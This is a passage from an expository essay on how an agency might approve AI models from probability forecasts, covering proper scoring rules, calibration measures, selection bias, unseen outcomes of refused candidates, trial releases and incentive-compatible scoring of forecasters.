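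Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments can lower the floor. This is their reply to another possible objection, that no activity would ever be safe enough because every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. With a 2% risk when both fail, the floor drops from one in 5,000 to one in 500,000. But two arguments often share an assumption. If a developer runs two different sets of prompts but uses the same faulty program to judge the answers, the second set gives little protection against that fault.

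## Scoring the probabilities

Once an agency knows how past candidates turned out, it can compare a forecaster's probabilities with the outcomes. One case proves little, because probabilities that are right for the available evidence can still favor an outcome that doesn't happen. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who correctly judges that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis for a patient who turns out to have psoriasis. Statisticians therefore use a formula called a scoring rule to give every forecast a penalty, and average the penalties over many cases.

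### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the stated probability that a candidate is unsafe, and let x be 1 if it turns out unsafe and 0 if safe. The Brier score is (p − x)². The logarithmic score is −ln p if the candidate is unsafe and −ln(1 − p) if it is safe. Lower scores are better.

A forecast that a candidate has a 2% chance of being unsafe gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a log score of 0.02 if the candidate is safe. If the candidate is unsafe, the scores are 0.96 and 3.9. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecast of 0% for an unsafe candidate gets an infinite penalty.

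Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating what she believes. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If she believes the probability is q and states p, she expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. For the log score, misstating the probability adds

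q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

to the expected penalty, which is also zero only when p = q.

Some natural penalties don't have this property. If the agency used the plain distance between p and x, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q). Whenever q is below 50%, this is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who believed the risk was 2% would do best to say 0%. The agency would then approve a candidate that it should refuse under the 99-to-1 rule.

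### Murphy's decomposition

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

average Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration and resolution terms are calculated from groups of candidates with the same stated probability. Calibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its actual frequency of unsafe cases. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall base rate b. Both averages are weighted by group size. Uncertainty is b(1 − b).

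The formula follows from the proof above. In a group with stated probability p and actual frequency f, the average score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging (p − f)² over all groups gives the calibration term. Averaging f(1 − f) gives b(1 − b) minus the resolution, which is the spread of the frequencies around b.

The table gives the results for the three forecasters who judged 1,000 candidates, 20 of them unsafe. Uncertainty is 0.0196 for all three.

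| Forecaster | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score | Log score | Total loss at t = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 980 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0184 | 0.074 | 380 |
| Overconfident | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0197 | 0.100 | 1,980 |

The overconfident forecaster's resolution is as good as the informed forecaster's, but her poor calibration slightly more than cancels this advantage. Her Brier score is therefore almost the same as the constant forecaster's, although her losses in the last column are twice as large.

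The 0.0012 of resolution that the constant forecaster lacks is also her grouping loss, measured as a variance. Hu and Wu (2024) show in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that the calibration term is how much the Brier score would improve if every stated probability were replaced with the actual frequency.

The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare scores from different populations. If only 0.1% of candidates are unsafe, a forecaster who always states the base rate has a Brier score of 0.001. That is far better than the informed forecaster's 0.0184, but only because the candidates are easier to predict.

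### A score as a sum of decision losses

The approval rule defines a proper score in which the forecaster's penalty is the agency's loss from acting on her forecast: L for a false approval, 1 for a false refusal and 0 for a correct decision. An honest forecast leads to the decision with the lowest expected loss according to her own beliefs, so she can't expect to do better by lying. But any other forecast on the same side of the threshold gets the same penalty, so this score gives her no reason to be precise.

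Mark Schervish proved a kind of converse in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of such losses over all possible thresholds. To write the sum, scale the losses so that at threshold c, a false approval costs 1 − c and a false refusal costs c. Their ratio is then the loss ratio that belongs to that threshold. The result is

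score = ∫₀¹ w(c) × (loss at threshold c) dc,

where w(c) is the weight that the score gives to threshold c.

The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. If a candidate is unsafe, the rule wrongly approves it at all thresholds above p, and integrating 2(1 − c) from p to 1 gives (1 − p)². If it is safe, the rule wrongly refuses it at all thresholds below p, and integrating 2c from 0 to p gives p². The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], so the 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as the 50% threshold.

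An agency that uses only one threshold may get a score made up mostly of losses it will never face. Suppose every model in a batch has a 2% risk of being unsafe. An accurate forecaster says 2%, and an optimist says 0.1%.

| Expected result per model | Accurate forecaster | Optimist | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.01960 | 0.01996 | 0.00036 |
| Log score | 0.098 | 0.139 | 0.041 |
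| Loss at t = 1% | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1 |

The two forecasts lead to different decisions only at thresholds between 0.1% and 2%, which is less than 2% of the range the Brier score averages over. The optimist's average score is therefore nearly as good as the accurate forecaster's. At the 1% threshold, however, each of her approvals has a regret of 1 unit, equal to the loss from refusing a safe model.

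Part of the contrast comes from the units, because the scaling counts a false refusal at the 1% threshold as only 0.01. But errors at irrelevant thresholds could still outweigh the one that matters if the units were changed. A forecaster who says 10% when the risk is 12% adds 0.0004 to her expected Brier score, more than the optimist does, though the agency would rightly refuse the model either way. The log score penalises that harmless error much less than the optimist's error. But it penalises a forecast of 30% for a 45% risk more than the optimist's error, though that forecast is just as harmless.

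Small differences in score are also hard to detect. With outcomes from 100 such models, there is a 40% chance that at most one is unsafe, in which case the optimist has the better Brier score. She has the better log score only if none is unsafe, which has a 13% chance. The agency would need about 870 outcomes for the expected difference in Brier score to be twice its standard error. It would need about 420 with the log score and about 780 if it compared losses at the 1% threshold.

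A forecaster can even have a clearly better Brier score than someone who always predicts the base rate and still do harm. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all events happen. The forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

Now suppose the events are unsafe candidates and the loss ratio is 9, so the threshold is 10%. An agency that uses the base rate refuses every candidate and loses 0.5 units per candidate. An agency that trusts the forecaster approves half of them, a fifth of which are unsafe. It loses 0.9 units per candidate from approving unsafe candidates and 0.1 from refusing safe ones, for a total of 1 unit, twice the first agency's loss.

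Kleinberg and colleagues prove that replacing the Brier score would not solve the problem. For any bounded proper score, they can construct forecasts that match the base rate on that score but do noticeably worse than it on another. A good average on one score therefore doesn't guarantee that every user of the forecasts will benefit.

### Weighting the relevant thresholds

An agency can design a score for its own decisions by weighting the thresholds it might use. Any non-negative weights give a proper score, because forecasters minimise their expected loss at every threshold by reporting the probability they believe.

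Suppose the members of an approval committee favour loss ratios from 49 to 199, which correspond to thresholds from 2% to 0.5%. The agency could score a forecaster by the average loss over all ratios in that range.

| Stated probability | Penalty if safe | Penalty if unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0 | 124 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 24.7 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |

A forecast of 0.1% leads to approval at every ratio in the range, so its penalty for an unsafe candidate is the average ratio, 124. A forecast of 1% leads to approval only at ratios below 99. When a candidate's true risk is 2%, the expected penalty is 2.48 for a forecast of 0.1% and 0.98 for an accurate forecast. The difference of 1.5 units is the average regret over the committee's loss ratios, so its members can readily interpret it.

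The table also shows that forecasts of 2% and 60% have the same penalties, so a forecaster has no incentive to distinguish between them. That may be acceptable if the agency will never approve candidates with either forecast, but could be a mistake if a later committee uses a higher threshold. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score restores the incentive, and the combined score is still proper.

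The weights can depend on the threshold but not on the outcome. If we scored only the forecasts for candidates that turned out unsafe, because those candidates are rare and important, a forecaster could get a perfect score by giving every candidate a 100% probability of being unsafe.

A more serious objection is that someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can often determine which forecaster scores better. With a loss ratio of 99, the constant forecaster does better than the overconfident one. With a ratio of 199, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the overconfident forecaster's probability of 0.9% for the risky group is now high enough for refusal. Her total loss is then 580, while the constant forecaster's is still 980. A developer who preferred the overconfident forecaster could argue for the higher ratio after seeing these results, and would appear to be asking for more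 caution.

The agency should therefore announce the weights before anyone sees the outcomes, and base them on the losses from the two mistakes. If those losses are in dispute, it can plot each forecaster's total loss at every threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no choice of weights can rank her lower. For example, the informed forecaster's loss is lower than the constant forecaster's at thresholds between 0.25% and 9%, and the same at all others. The curves of the constant and overconfident forecasters cross, so choosing between them requires a judgment about the losses from the two mistakes.

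### Expected and maximum calibration error

Machine learning researchers often measure calibration separately from overall performance. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between stated probability and actual frequency,

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − fₖ|,

where nₖ of the N candidates have the stated probability pₖ, and fₖ is the share of them that turn out unsafe. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest of these distances. The overconfident forecaster is wrong only about the risky fifth of her candidates, so her MCE is 8.1 percentage points and her ECE is 1.62 points.

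The average regret from miscalibration is at most (1 + L) × ECE, because regret never exceeds (1 + L) times the error. For the overconfident forecaster under the 99-to-1 rule, this limit is 1.62 units per candidate, and her actual calibration regret is 1.6. The two figures are close because almost all of her error lies above the threshold.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is usually a very inexact measure of regret. In an example by Hu and Wu, a forecaster says 40% when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Her ECE is 20 percentage points, but at a threshold of 50% her forecasts cause no regret. ECE also counts errors that matter only at different thresholds, and no single user can be affected by all of them.

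Hu and Wu give a second example in which the forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range. With 10,000 cases, there could be 100 different stated probabilities, all one percentage point too high, giving an ECE of 0.01. Any single threshold lies between the stated and true probabilities for only one or two of these values, so the other forecasts can't lead to wrong decisions at that threshold. For any payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.0008 per case, less than a tenth of the ECE.

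MCE is useful if the agency wants a limit on the regret for every stated probability, since an average can hide a large error in a small group. But a single case can determine the MCE. If the forecaster says 30% only once and that candidate is safe, the measured MCE is at least 30 points, even if 30% was the right probability.

### Calibration decision loss and U-calibration

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL), the largest loss from miscalibration in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, avoids adding up errors that no one user would suffer. For yes-or-no events, they prove that

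ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The two limits are far apart, and Hu and Wu give examples close to each one, so there is no fixed conversion between the measures. CDL is the loss in an actual decision problem. ECE summarizes errors in probabilities, and Hu and Wu prove that it is not the loss from miscalibration under any proper score.

CDL covers decisions with any number of possible actions, but a search over single thresholds can estimate it to within a factor of two, because Hu and Wu prove that the largest loss at any single threshold is at least half the CDL. The overconfident forecaster's worst threshold is just above 0.9%, where the loss is about 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale, so her CDL is between about 0.016 and 0.032. Even a loss this small is enough to make her forecasts worse than useless to an agency with a loss ratio of 99.

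Hu and Wu's main theorem covers a forecaster who makes T predictions in sequence and learns each outcome before the next prediction. They give an efficient method whose expected CDL is at most a constant times (ln T)/√T, even if an opponent who knows the method and all previous forecasts chooses the outcomes. The method must choose its forecasts partly at random, and the opponent must choose each outcome without seeing the current forecast. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant had proved that no method can reduce ECE that quickly against every opponent, so a low CDL is easier to guarantee, and it still protects all users.

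This theorem also shows why calibration alone can't identify a good forecaster. The method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so someone could follow it for years and become nearly calibrated while knowing nothing about the candidates she was judging.

U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced, is a weaker standard than CDL. It compares a user who trusts the forecasts with one who knows only the overall base rate, and takes the largest difference over all bounded proper scores. CDL compares the user with someone who knows the actual frequency behind each stated probability. A low U-calibration error means that trusting the forecasts is never much worse than ignoring them, while a low CDL means that users also have little to gain from recalibrating them.

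Hu and Wu show how the two measures differ with an example in which half of the candidates are unsafe. A forecaster gives every safe candidate a 25% probability of being unsafe and every unsafe candidate a 75% probability. At every threshold, her forecasts are at least as useful as the base rate, so her U-calibration error is zero. But an agency with a threshold of 20% would refuse all the candidates, including the safe ones. Recalibration would change 25% to 0% and 75% to 100%, and the agency would then make no mistakes. Her CDL is at least about 0.17.

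In Rothblum and Yona's medical terms, a forecaster with zero U-calibration error is not clinically harmful at any threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration is enough to ensure this, because no user's regret relative to the base rate can exceed a small multiple of the calibration error. They also prove that ordinary calibration isn't necessary, and give a randomised forecasting method whose total U-calibration error over T predictions grows only in proportion to √T. Their theorem assumes that payoffs stay within fixed limits and that an opponent chooses all the outcomes in advance.

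### Smooth calibration

ECE and CDL can change a lot when the forecasts barely change. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says there is a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and a 49.99% chance on days when it always rains. Her ECE is 50 points, but moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make her perfectly calibrated, because half the days are rainy. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever her original forecast is above 50% makes the wrong decision every day.

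The distance to calibration is the average amount by which the forecasts must change to become perfectly calibrated, in this case 0.01 points. The smooth calibration error, a closely related measure, is the largest total you can get by multiplying each forecast's error by a weight that changes only gradually as the forecast changes. In the rain example, 50.01% and 49.99% must have almost the same weight, so their opposite errors nearly cancel. Both measures are convenient for machine learning because tiny changes in a model's output don't affect them much.

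For approvals, this insensitivity can be dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, and a forecaster gives the unsafe ones a probability of 0.9999% and the safe ones 1.0001%. Her forecasts are within 0.0001 percentage points of perfect calibration, since a forecast of 1% for every candidate would be perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 1%, the agency approves the 10 unsafe candidates and refuses the 990 safe ones. Its total loss is 1,980, twice the loss from approving or refusing all of them.

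Hartline and colleagues prove that adding random noise to forecasts can limit this kind of damage. If the rain forecaster adds noise much larger than 0.01 points to each forecast, it will rain on close to 50% of the days that receive any given published number. In general, if the original forecasts are within a distance ε of calibration, a suitable amount of noise reduces both ECE and CDL to at most a constant times √ε.

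The theorem assumes that whoever adds the noise knows ε but not the outcomes. Under those conditions, no other method has a guarantee that shrinks faster than √ε. For any method that works through the forecasts in order, Hartline and colleagues find two sequences, both within ε of calibration, and show that the method's expected ECE is at least √ε/8 on one of them. A similar limit applies to CDL.

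The square root makes this guarantee weak for low approval thresholds. Ignoring the constant, a forecaster 0.01 percentage points from calibration has an ε of 0.0001, so √ε is 0.01. With a loss ratio of 99, this limits regret to about 1 unit per candidate, which an agency can already guarantee by refusing everyone. To guarantee a regret of about 0.1 units, the forecaster would have to be within 0.0001 percentage points of calibration.

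Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that examples like the rain forecaster are extreme. If the error in the forecasts changes gradually with the stated probability, ECE is at most of order √ε even without added noise. An agency could reasonably expect such gradual change in many statistical models, but it would need evidence from the model's own forecasts.

### Measuring calibration from a sample

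An agency has to estimate all of these quantities from a finite number of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 models slightly different probabilities, all close to 2% and all exactly right. Each stated probability occurs only once, so its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. The measured ECE will be about 3.9 percentage points, although the true ECE is zero. Collecting more models won't reduce this error if each one has a different stated probability.

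*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* proves that no calibration measure can both limit the regret of everyone who acts on the exact forecasts and be certain to approach zero as the sample from a calibrated forecaster grows. For a measure to work in practice, researchers must either protect users from fewer kinds of error or ask them to use the forecasts differently.

The cutoff calibration error takes the first approach. It is the largest gap, over all ranges of stated probability, between the predicted and actual number of unsafe cases in the range, as a share of all candidates. This is easy to estimate, but errors that alternate between too high and too low cancel out within a range. The measure therefore limits only the regret that corrections could remove while keeping the forecasts in the same order.

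Other measures require users to round the forecasts before acting on them. Rounding puts many cases in each group, so the frequencies become meaningful. The simplest such measure is ECE calculated after rounding. The paper proposes a more elaborate one, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL). It rounds each forecast randomly up or down to a point on a grid, with chances that keep the average the same. On a grid with steps of 1%, a forecast of 0.3% becomes 1% with a probability of 30% and 0% otherwise. SCDL then finds the threshold at which the rounded forecasts cause the largest loss, after allowing for the rounding. The size of the grid steps is set so that the measured loss and the rounding error are about equal.

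The table compares the measures for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The last column gives the rate, leaving out constants, at which the measured error falls towards zero as the number of cases, T, increases.

| Measure | Users it protects | Error in a sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDL | anyone who acts on the exact forecast | may never shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | only against order-preserving corrections | 1/√T |
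| Square root of the smooth calibration error | those who add noise or round suitably | 1/T^(1/4) |
| ECE after rounding | those who round in the same way | 1/T^(1/3) |
| SCDL | those who round in the same way | (ln T)/√T |

The paper's first main theorem is that if the T cases are independent draws from one population, the expected difference between sample and population SCDL is at most a constant times (ln T)^1.5/√T, whether or not the forecaster is calibrated. The second is that if a user's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and she rounds the forecasts on a suitable grid, her regret from not switching actions is at most four times the SCDL. No measure that protects all such users can have a sampling error that falls faster than 1/√T.

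These rates describe very large samples. If the constants were equal, (ln T)/√T would be smaller than 1/T^(1/3) only with more than 20 million cases. In the experiments, however, SCDL varied least from sample to sample in most settings. It also continued to track regret when the best correction would have changed the order of the forecasts, while the cutoff error did not.

For an agency with a high loss ratio, even SCDL requires far too much data. An SCDL of 0.01 allows a regret of 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is almost 4 units when L is 99. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 units per candidate would require an SCDL of about 0.00025. With a sampling error of 1/√T, measuring a value that small would take about 16 million outcomes. The grid would also need steps much smaller than the threshold. If the steps were 6.25%, a forecast of 2% would round down to 0% about two-thirds of the time,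 and the agency would approve a candidate it should refuse.

### Which measure to use

An agency with one known threshold should measure the loss at that threshold. Hundreds or a few thousand outcomes may be enough to check Hoessly's two conditions, if the unsafe shares among approved and refused candidates are far from t. A low ECE is reassuring only if it is small compared with 1/(1 + L).

CDL is the right standard for a forecaster who has many unknown users and wants none of them to lose from taking her numbers literally. She can estimate it reliably only if she uses just a few different probabilities or her users agree to round them. U-calibration is enough if she promises only that her forecasts are at least as useful as the base rate. Hullman and colleagues add that calibration is useful when people base their decisions only on the forecast. A user with other evidence about a candidate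 can't assume that 2% is still the right probability for that candidate.

To compare forecasters, the agency should use a proper score on the same candidates, with weights it has announced in advance. Calibration measures are unsuitable because a forecaster who gives every candidate the base rate does perfectly on all of them. The log score is a reasonable default when the thresholds are low but uncertain, as long as forecasters can't state exactly 0% or 100%. These comparisons need outcomes for refused candidates as well as approved ones, but an agency that acts on the forecasts will usually never see the outcomes for the candidates it refuses.

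## What happens to estimates once approval depends on them

An agency that bases approval on forecasts also affects those forecasts. It approves the candidates with the lowest stated probabilities of harm, and many of those probabilities are low because the forecaster made a mistake. It never finds out whether the candidates it refused were unsafe. Forecasters who know how the agency will use their numbers may also have a reason to distort them.

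### Selection favours underestimates

Suppose 500 AI models each have a 0.4% probability of being unsafe, and another 500 each have a 6% probability. An assessor labels each model low-risk or high-risk, with an 80% chance of being correct. She states a probability of 0.4% for every model she labels low-risk and 6% for the others.

| Label | Models at 0.4% | Models at 6% | Stated probability | Actual frequency |
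| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk | 400 | 100 | 0.4% | 1.52% |
| High-risk | 100 | 400 | 6% | 4.88% |

Her stated probabilities average 3.2%, which matches the share of the 1,000 models that are unsafe, so checking the overall average would reveal no error. But under the 99-to-1 rule, the agency approves the models she labels low-risk, and a fifth of those are actually high-risk. The agency expects two unsafe models among its 500 approvals, when it should expect 7.6. The actual frequency of unsafe models among the approvals, 1.52%, is above the 1% threshold, so each approval has a regret of 0.52 units, or 260 in total.

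James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which considers analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option probably ranks first partly because of a lucky error. If three projects are all worth nothing, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten projects, it is too high by 1.54. An approval threshold also selects for favourable errors, even though the candidates don't compete with one another.

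Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with what is known about the whole population. In the example, this means recalibrating by replacing the stated probabilities with the base rates for the two labels, 1.52% and 4.88%. Selection then no longer causes a surprise. The rule refuses every model, and the total loss falls from 1,228 units to 968.

The right adjustment depends on which models developers submit. If 800 of the 1,000 were of the safer type, the actual frequency among models labeled low-risk would be 0.73%, and approving those models would be correct. If only 250 were, the frequency would be 2.8%. An agency that becomes known for lenient assessments may attract more models of the riskier type, which would make its old adjustment too small.

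Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If developers can submit a model for up to three independent assessments and need only one low-risk label, the actual frequency among approved models rises to 2.2%. If the agency instead requires three independent assessors to agree on the low-risk label, the frequency falls to 0.49%. The agency approves only about 260 models under this rule, but its total loss is 834 units, less than if it refused every model.

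### Outcomes the agency never sees

An agency could eventually discover the error in the low-risk label by counting unsafe models among its approvals, but it can't check the high-risk label this way because it refuses those models. If the models labelled 6% really had a risk of 0.5%, the agency would lose 250 units by refusing 500 of them, and its records would look the same as if the label were correct. Experience therefore tends to correct forecasts that are too optimistic and leave overly cautious ones in place.

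Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because a decision determines which cases get a known outcome, or label. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives two examples: nobody can observe whether a defendant who was denied bail would have broken its conditions, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning.

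Medical researchers had already studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. Suppose a quick test detects 80 of 100 sick patients, and doctors then order the definitive test for everyone with a positive result but only a tenth of those with a negative one. They will confirm the 80 detected cases and about two of the 20 missed ones, so the quick test will seem to detect about 98% of cases instead of 80%.

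Training a new forecasting model on the agency's records doesn't solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such a model estimates how often approved candidates are unsafe, while its users want to know the risk among all candidates. If reviewers rejected every candidate with some worrying feature that the records omit, the model will understate the risk of new candidates that have it.

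Without further assumptions, the records give only a very wide range for the base rate. If 8 of 500 approved models turn out unsafe and the agency refused another 500, between 0.8% and 50.8% of all 1,000 could be unsafe. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise reports only a range when the people deciding had information that is missing from the records. To get a single figure, it assumes that the decision was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision. A strict approval threshold violates the second assumption, because a candidate with a stated probability of 6% has no chance of approval.

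Differences between reviewers can provide some of the missing information about refused candidates. Suppose an agency assigns candidates to reviewers at random. Strict reviewers approve 400 of 1,000, including 4 unsafe ones, and lenient reviewers approve 600 of 1,000, including 12 unsafe ones. If the lenient reviewers would approve everything the strict ones would, their 200 additional approvals include about 8 unsafe candidates. The risk among these borderline cases is about 4%, so the strict reviewers are right to refuse them. This comparison still provides no information about candidates that every reviewer refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using human experts' judgment in place of the missing outcome when they consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would also build any mistake they share into the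 new model.

Missing outcomes also affect how the public judges regulators. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) recounts Milton Friedman's argument that regulators worry only about mistaken approvals. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has replied that patient groups made the harm from delaying good drugs more visible. Malladi's model assumes that everyone eventually learns a product's quality even if the regulator refuses it, for instance because another country approves it. When another country does approve a refused product, the agency can use the outcomes there to check its decision.

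### How many approvals it takes

Useful evidence accumulates slowly even for approved candidates. As with a clean test record, an agency needs 149 approvals without a failure to rule out a 2% risk at the 5% level, and 299 to rule out a 1% risk. But each trial is now a product released to the public and followed for perhaps a year. An agency that approves ten models a year would take 15 years to reach 149, and by then the early models would be a poor guide to the latest ones.

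A good forecaster may also fail this test. If each approved model has a true risk of 0.4%, there is only a 30% chance that 299 of them will all be safe. An agency that tolerates one failure needs 473 approvals to rule out a 1% risk.

With fewer approvals, a clean record hardly distinguishes a good assessor from a bad one. The first 50 approvals have a 46% chance of all being safe if the actual risk is 1.52%, as in the example above, and an 82% chance if it is 0.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.57, so someone who initially thought the assessor was equally likely to be good or bad would still assign a 36% probability to bad after 50 safe approvals.

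### Trial releases

An agency can release candidates to a limited number of users to observe outcomes sooner, including outcomes for candidates it would otherwise refuse. A limited release has a lower expected loss than full approval only if limiting the users also limits the harm.

Suppose a model has a 3% probability of being unsafe. A trial exposes the public to 5% of the harm that an unsafe model would do and reveals 80% of unsafe models, which the agency then withdraws. It never condemns a safe model, but the delay costs 0.1 units if the model is safe. Models that pass go on to full release. With L = 99, the expected loss is

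0.03 × 99 × (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) + 0.97 × 0.1 ≈ 0.81 units,

compared with 0.97 for refusing the model and 2.97 for approving it immediately. After a clean trial, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 0.6%, so full release is the right decision.

The trial is better than refusal only if it exposes the public to less than about 12% of the full harm. That seems plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of patients who ask. It seems much less plausible for a model that could help someone design a weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

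*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) derives a two-stage rule of this kind from an economic model. The regulator first allows immediate release or requires a trial on a limited group, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. Larger trials are more likely to produce information, but with diminishing returns. For example, if 10,000 users were needed to be sure of learning something, 100 users might give a 10% chance and 2,500 a 50% chance.

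As an alternative, economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm a product does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that such taxes fail when developers are more optimistic than society. A developer who thinks harm is very unlikely expects to pay very little tax, and the regulator can't set a higher rate to compensate without knowing what the developer believes. Under the two-stage rule, the regulator doesn't need to know this because it makes the decision itself.

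This is a good argument for trials over taxes, but it assumes that the harm to others is proportional to the number of users, that the regulator can withdraw the algorithm after the trial, and that short-run harm equals long-run harm on average. A model whose dangerous uses take years to discover would break the last assumption, and the trial would make it look too safe. The regulator also acts on society's beliefs about the risk, so the rule protects against an optimistic developer but not against a poorly calibrated regulator.

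Financial regulators have used similar trials since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced its "regulatory sandbox". Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer voluntarily limiting a release.

Malladi argues that partial approval can be worthwhile even if the regulator learns nothing from it. A regulator who doesn't know the probability, and fears blame for whichever mistake she makes, can limit her largest possible regret by approving a product for part of the market. If false approval and false rejection are equally bad, approving it for half the market cuts that regret from 1 unit to 0.5. But with L = 99, her best option is to approve it for 1% of the market, which only cuts the regret from 1 unit to 0.99. When false approval is this much worse than false rejection,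 almost all the value of partial approval has to come from what the regulator learns.

### Scoring a forecast that decides what happens

Proper scores reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect whether anyone sees the outcome. Suppose an agency applies the Brier penalty to a forecaster for each approved candidate but applies no penalty for refused ones, whose outcomes it never learns. If she believes a candidate has a 0.5% risk, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of about 0.005. She can avoid that penalty by reporting 2%, because the agency will then refuse the candidate.

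Now suppose the agency pays her 1 minus the Brier penalty for each approved candidate, and still nothing for refusals. If she believes the risk is 3%, she earns nothing by reporting 3%, because the candidate is refused, but she can expect about 0.97 by reporting 0.9%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change incentives in ordinary forecasting, but here it makes her want every candidate approved, when before she wanted them all refused.

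In this simple case, a fixed charge for each refusal solves the problem. If the charge is t(1 − t), or 0.0099 at a threshold of 1%, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.5% does better with an honest forecast than with a refusal. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% would expect a penalty of at least 0.0295 after an approval, so she prefers the charge. But she has no reason to be precise about candidates above the threshold, because the charge is the same whether she says 2% or 60%.

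Economists first met this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders in these markets forecast the result of each action, the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the market cancels all bets on the other actions. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying. They proved that no scoring rule can give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about every action if the decision-maker always takes the one that looks best.

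*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If she reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she reports solar's chance honestly but claims that wind has none, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

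Chen and colleagues prove that a market gives traders the right incentives only if the decision-maker takes every action with some probability, however small, and divides the score by the probability of the action taken. For example, an agency could approve a random 1% of the candidates it would normally refuse and multiply the scores for those candidates by 100. The expected score is then the same as if the agency had approved and checked every candidate.

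These random approvals would also let the agency observe outcomes for the kinds of candidates it usually refuses. At a risk of 6%, each random approval has a regret of 5 units, so a 1% rate adds an average of only 0.05 units per refused candidate. But at a risk of 60%, each one has a regret of 59 units, and the agency would have to release a product it expects to be unsafe. This could be acceptable for small loans, but a drug regulator would be unlikely to do it. If forecasters doubted that the agency would go through with it, they would have no reason to be accurate about dangerous candidates.

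*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a decision-maker who always follows an expert's recommendation, without randomisation. It proves that a payment scheme can reward the expert for recommending the best action and correctly stating its expected value, but not for forecasting anything else about the consequences. An expert who earned more for accurate forecasts in general would prefer actions with predictable results, including actions that are certain to fail.

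All the schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If a safe approval gains 1 unit, an unsafe approval loses 99, and a refusal counts as 0, an expert with a 1% share gains 0.01 units from a safe approval and loses 0.99 from an unsafe one. She therefore wants approval exactly when she thinks the risk is below 1%. To learn her probability as well, the agency can offer more shares at rising prices. If she thinks the risk is 0.5%, the whole project has an expected value of 0.5 units, so she will stop buying when the price of a 1% share reaches 0.005 units. She must never be able to bet against the project, since she could then profit from recommending a bad one.

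If the only possible results are safe and unsafe, the agency can work out the probability from the expected value. If it wanted separate probabilities for minor incidents and catastrophes, shares wouldn't give the expert a reason to state them accurately. Someone with no useful knowledge would also earn money from free shares, so the agency still has to choose its experts carefully.

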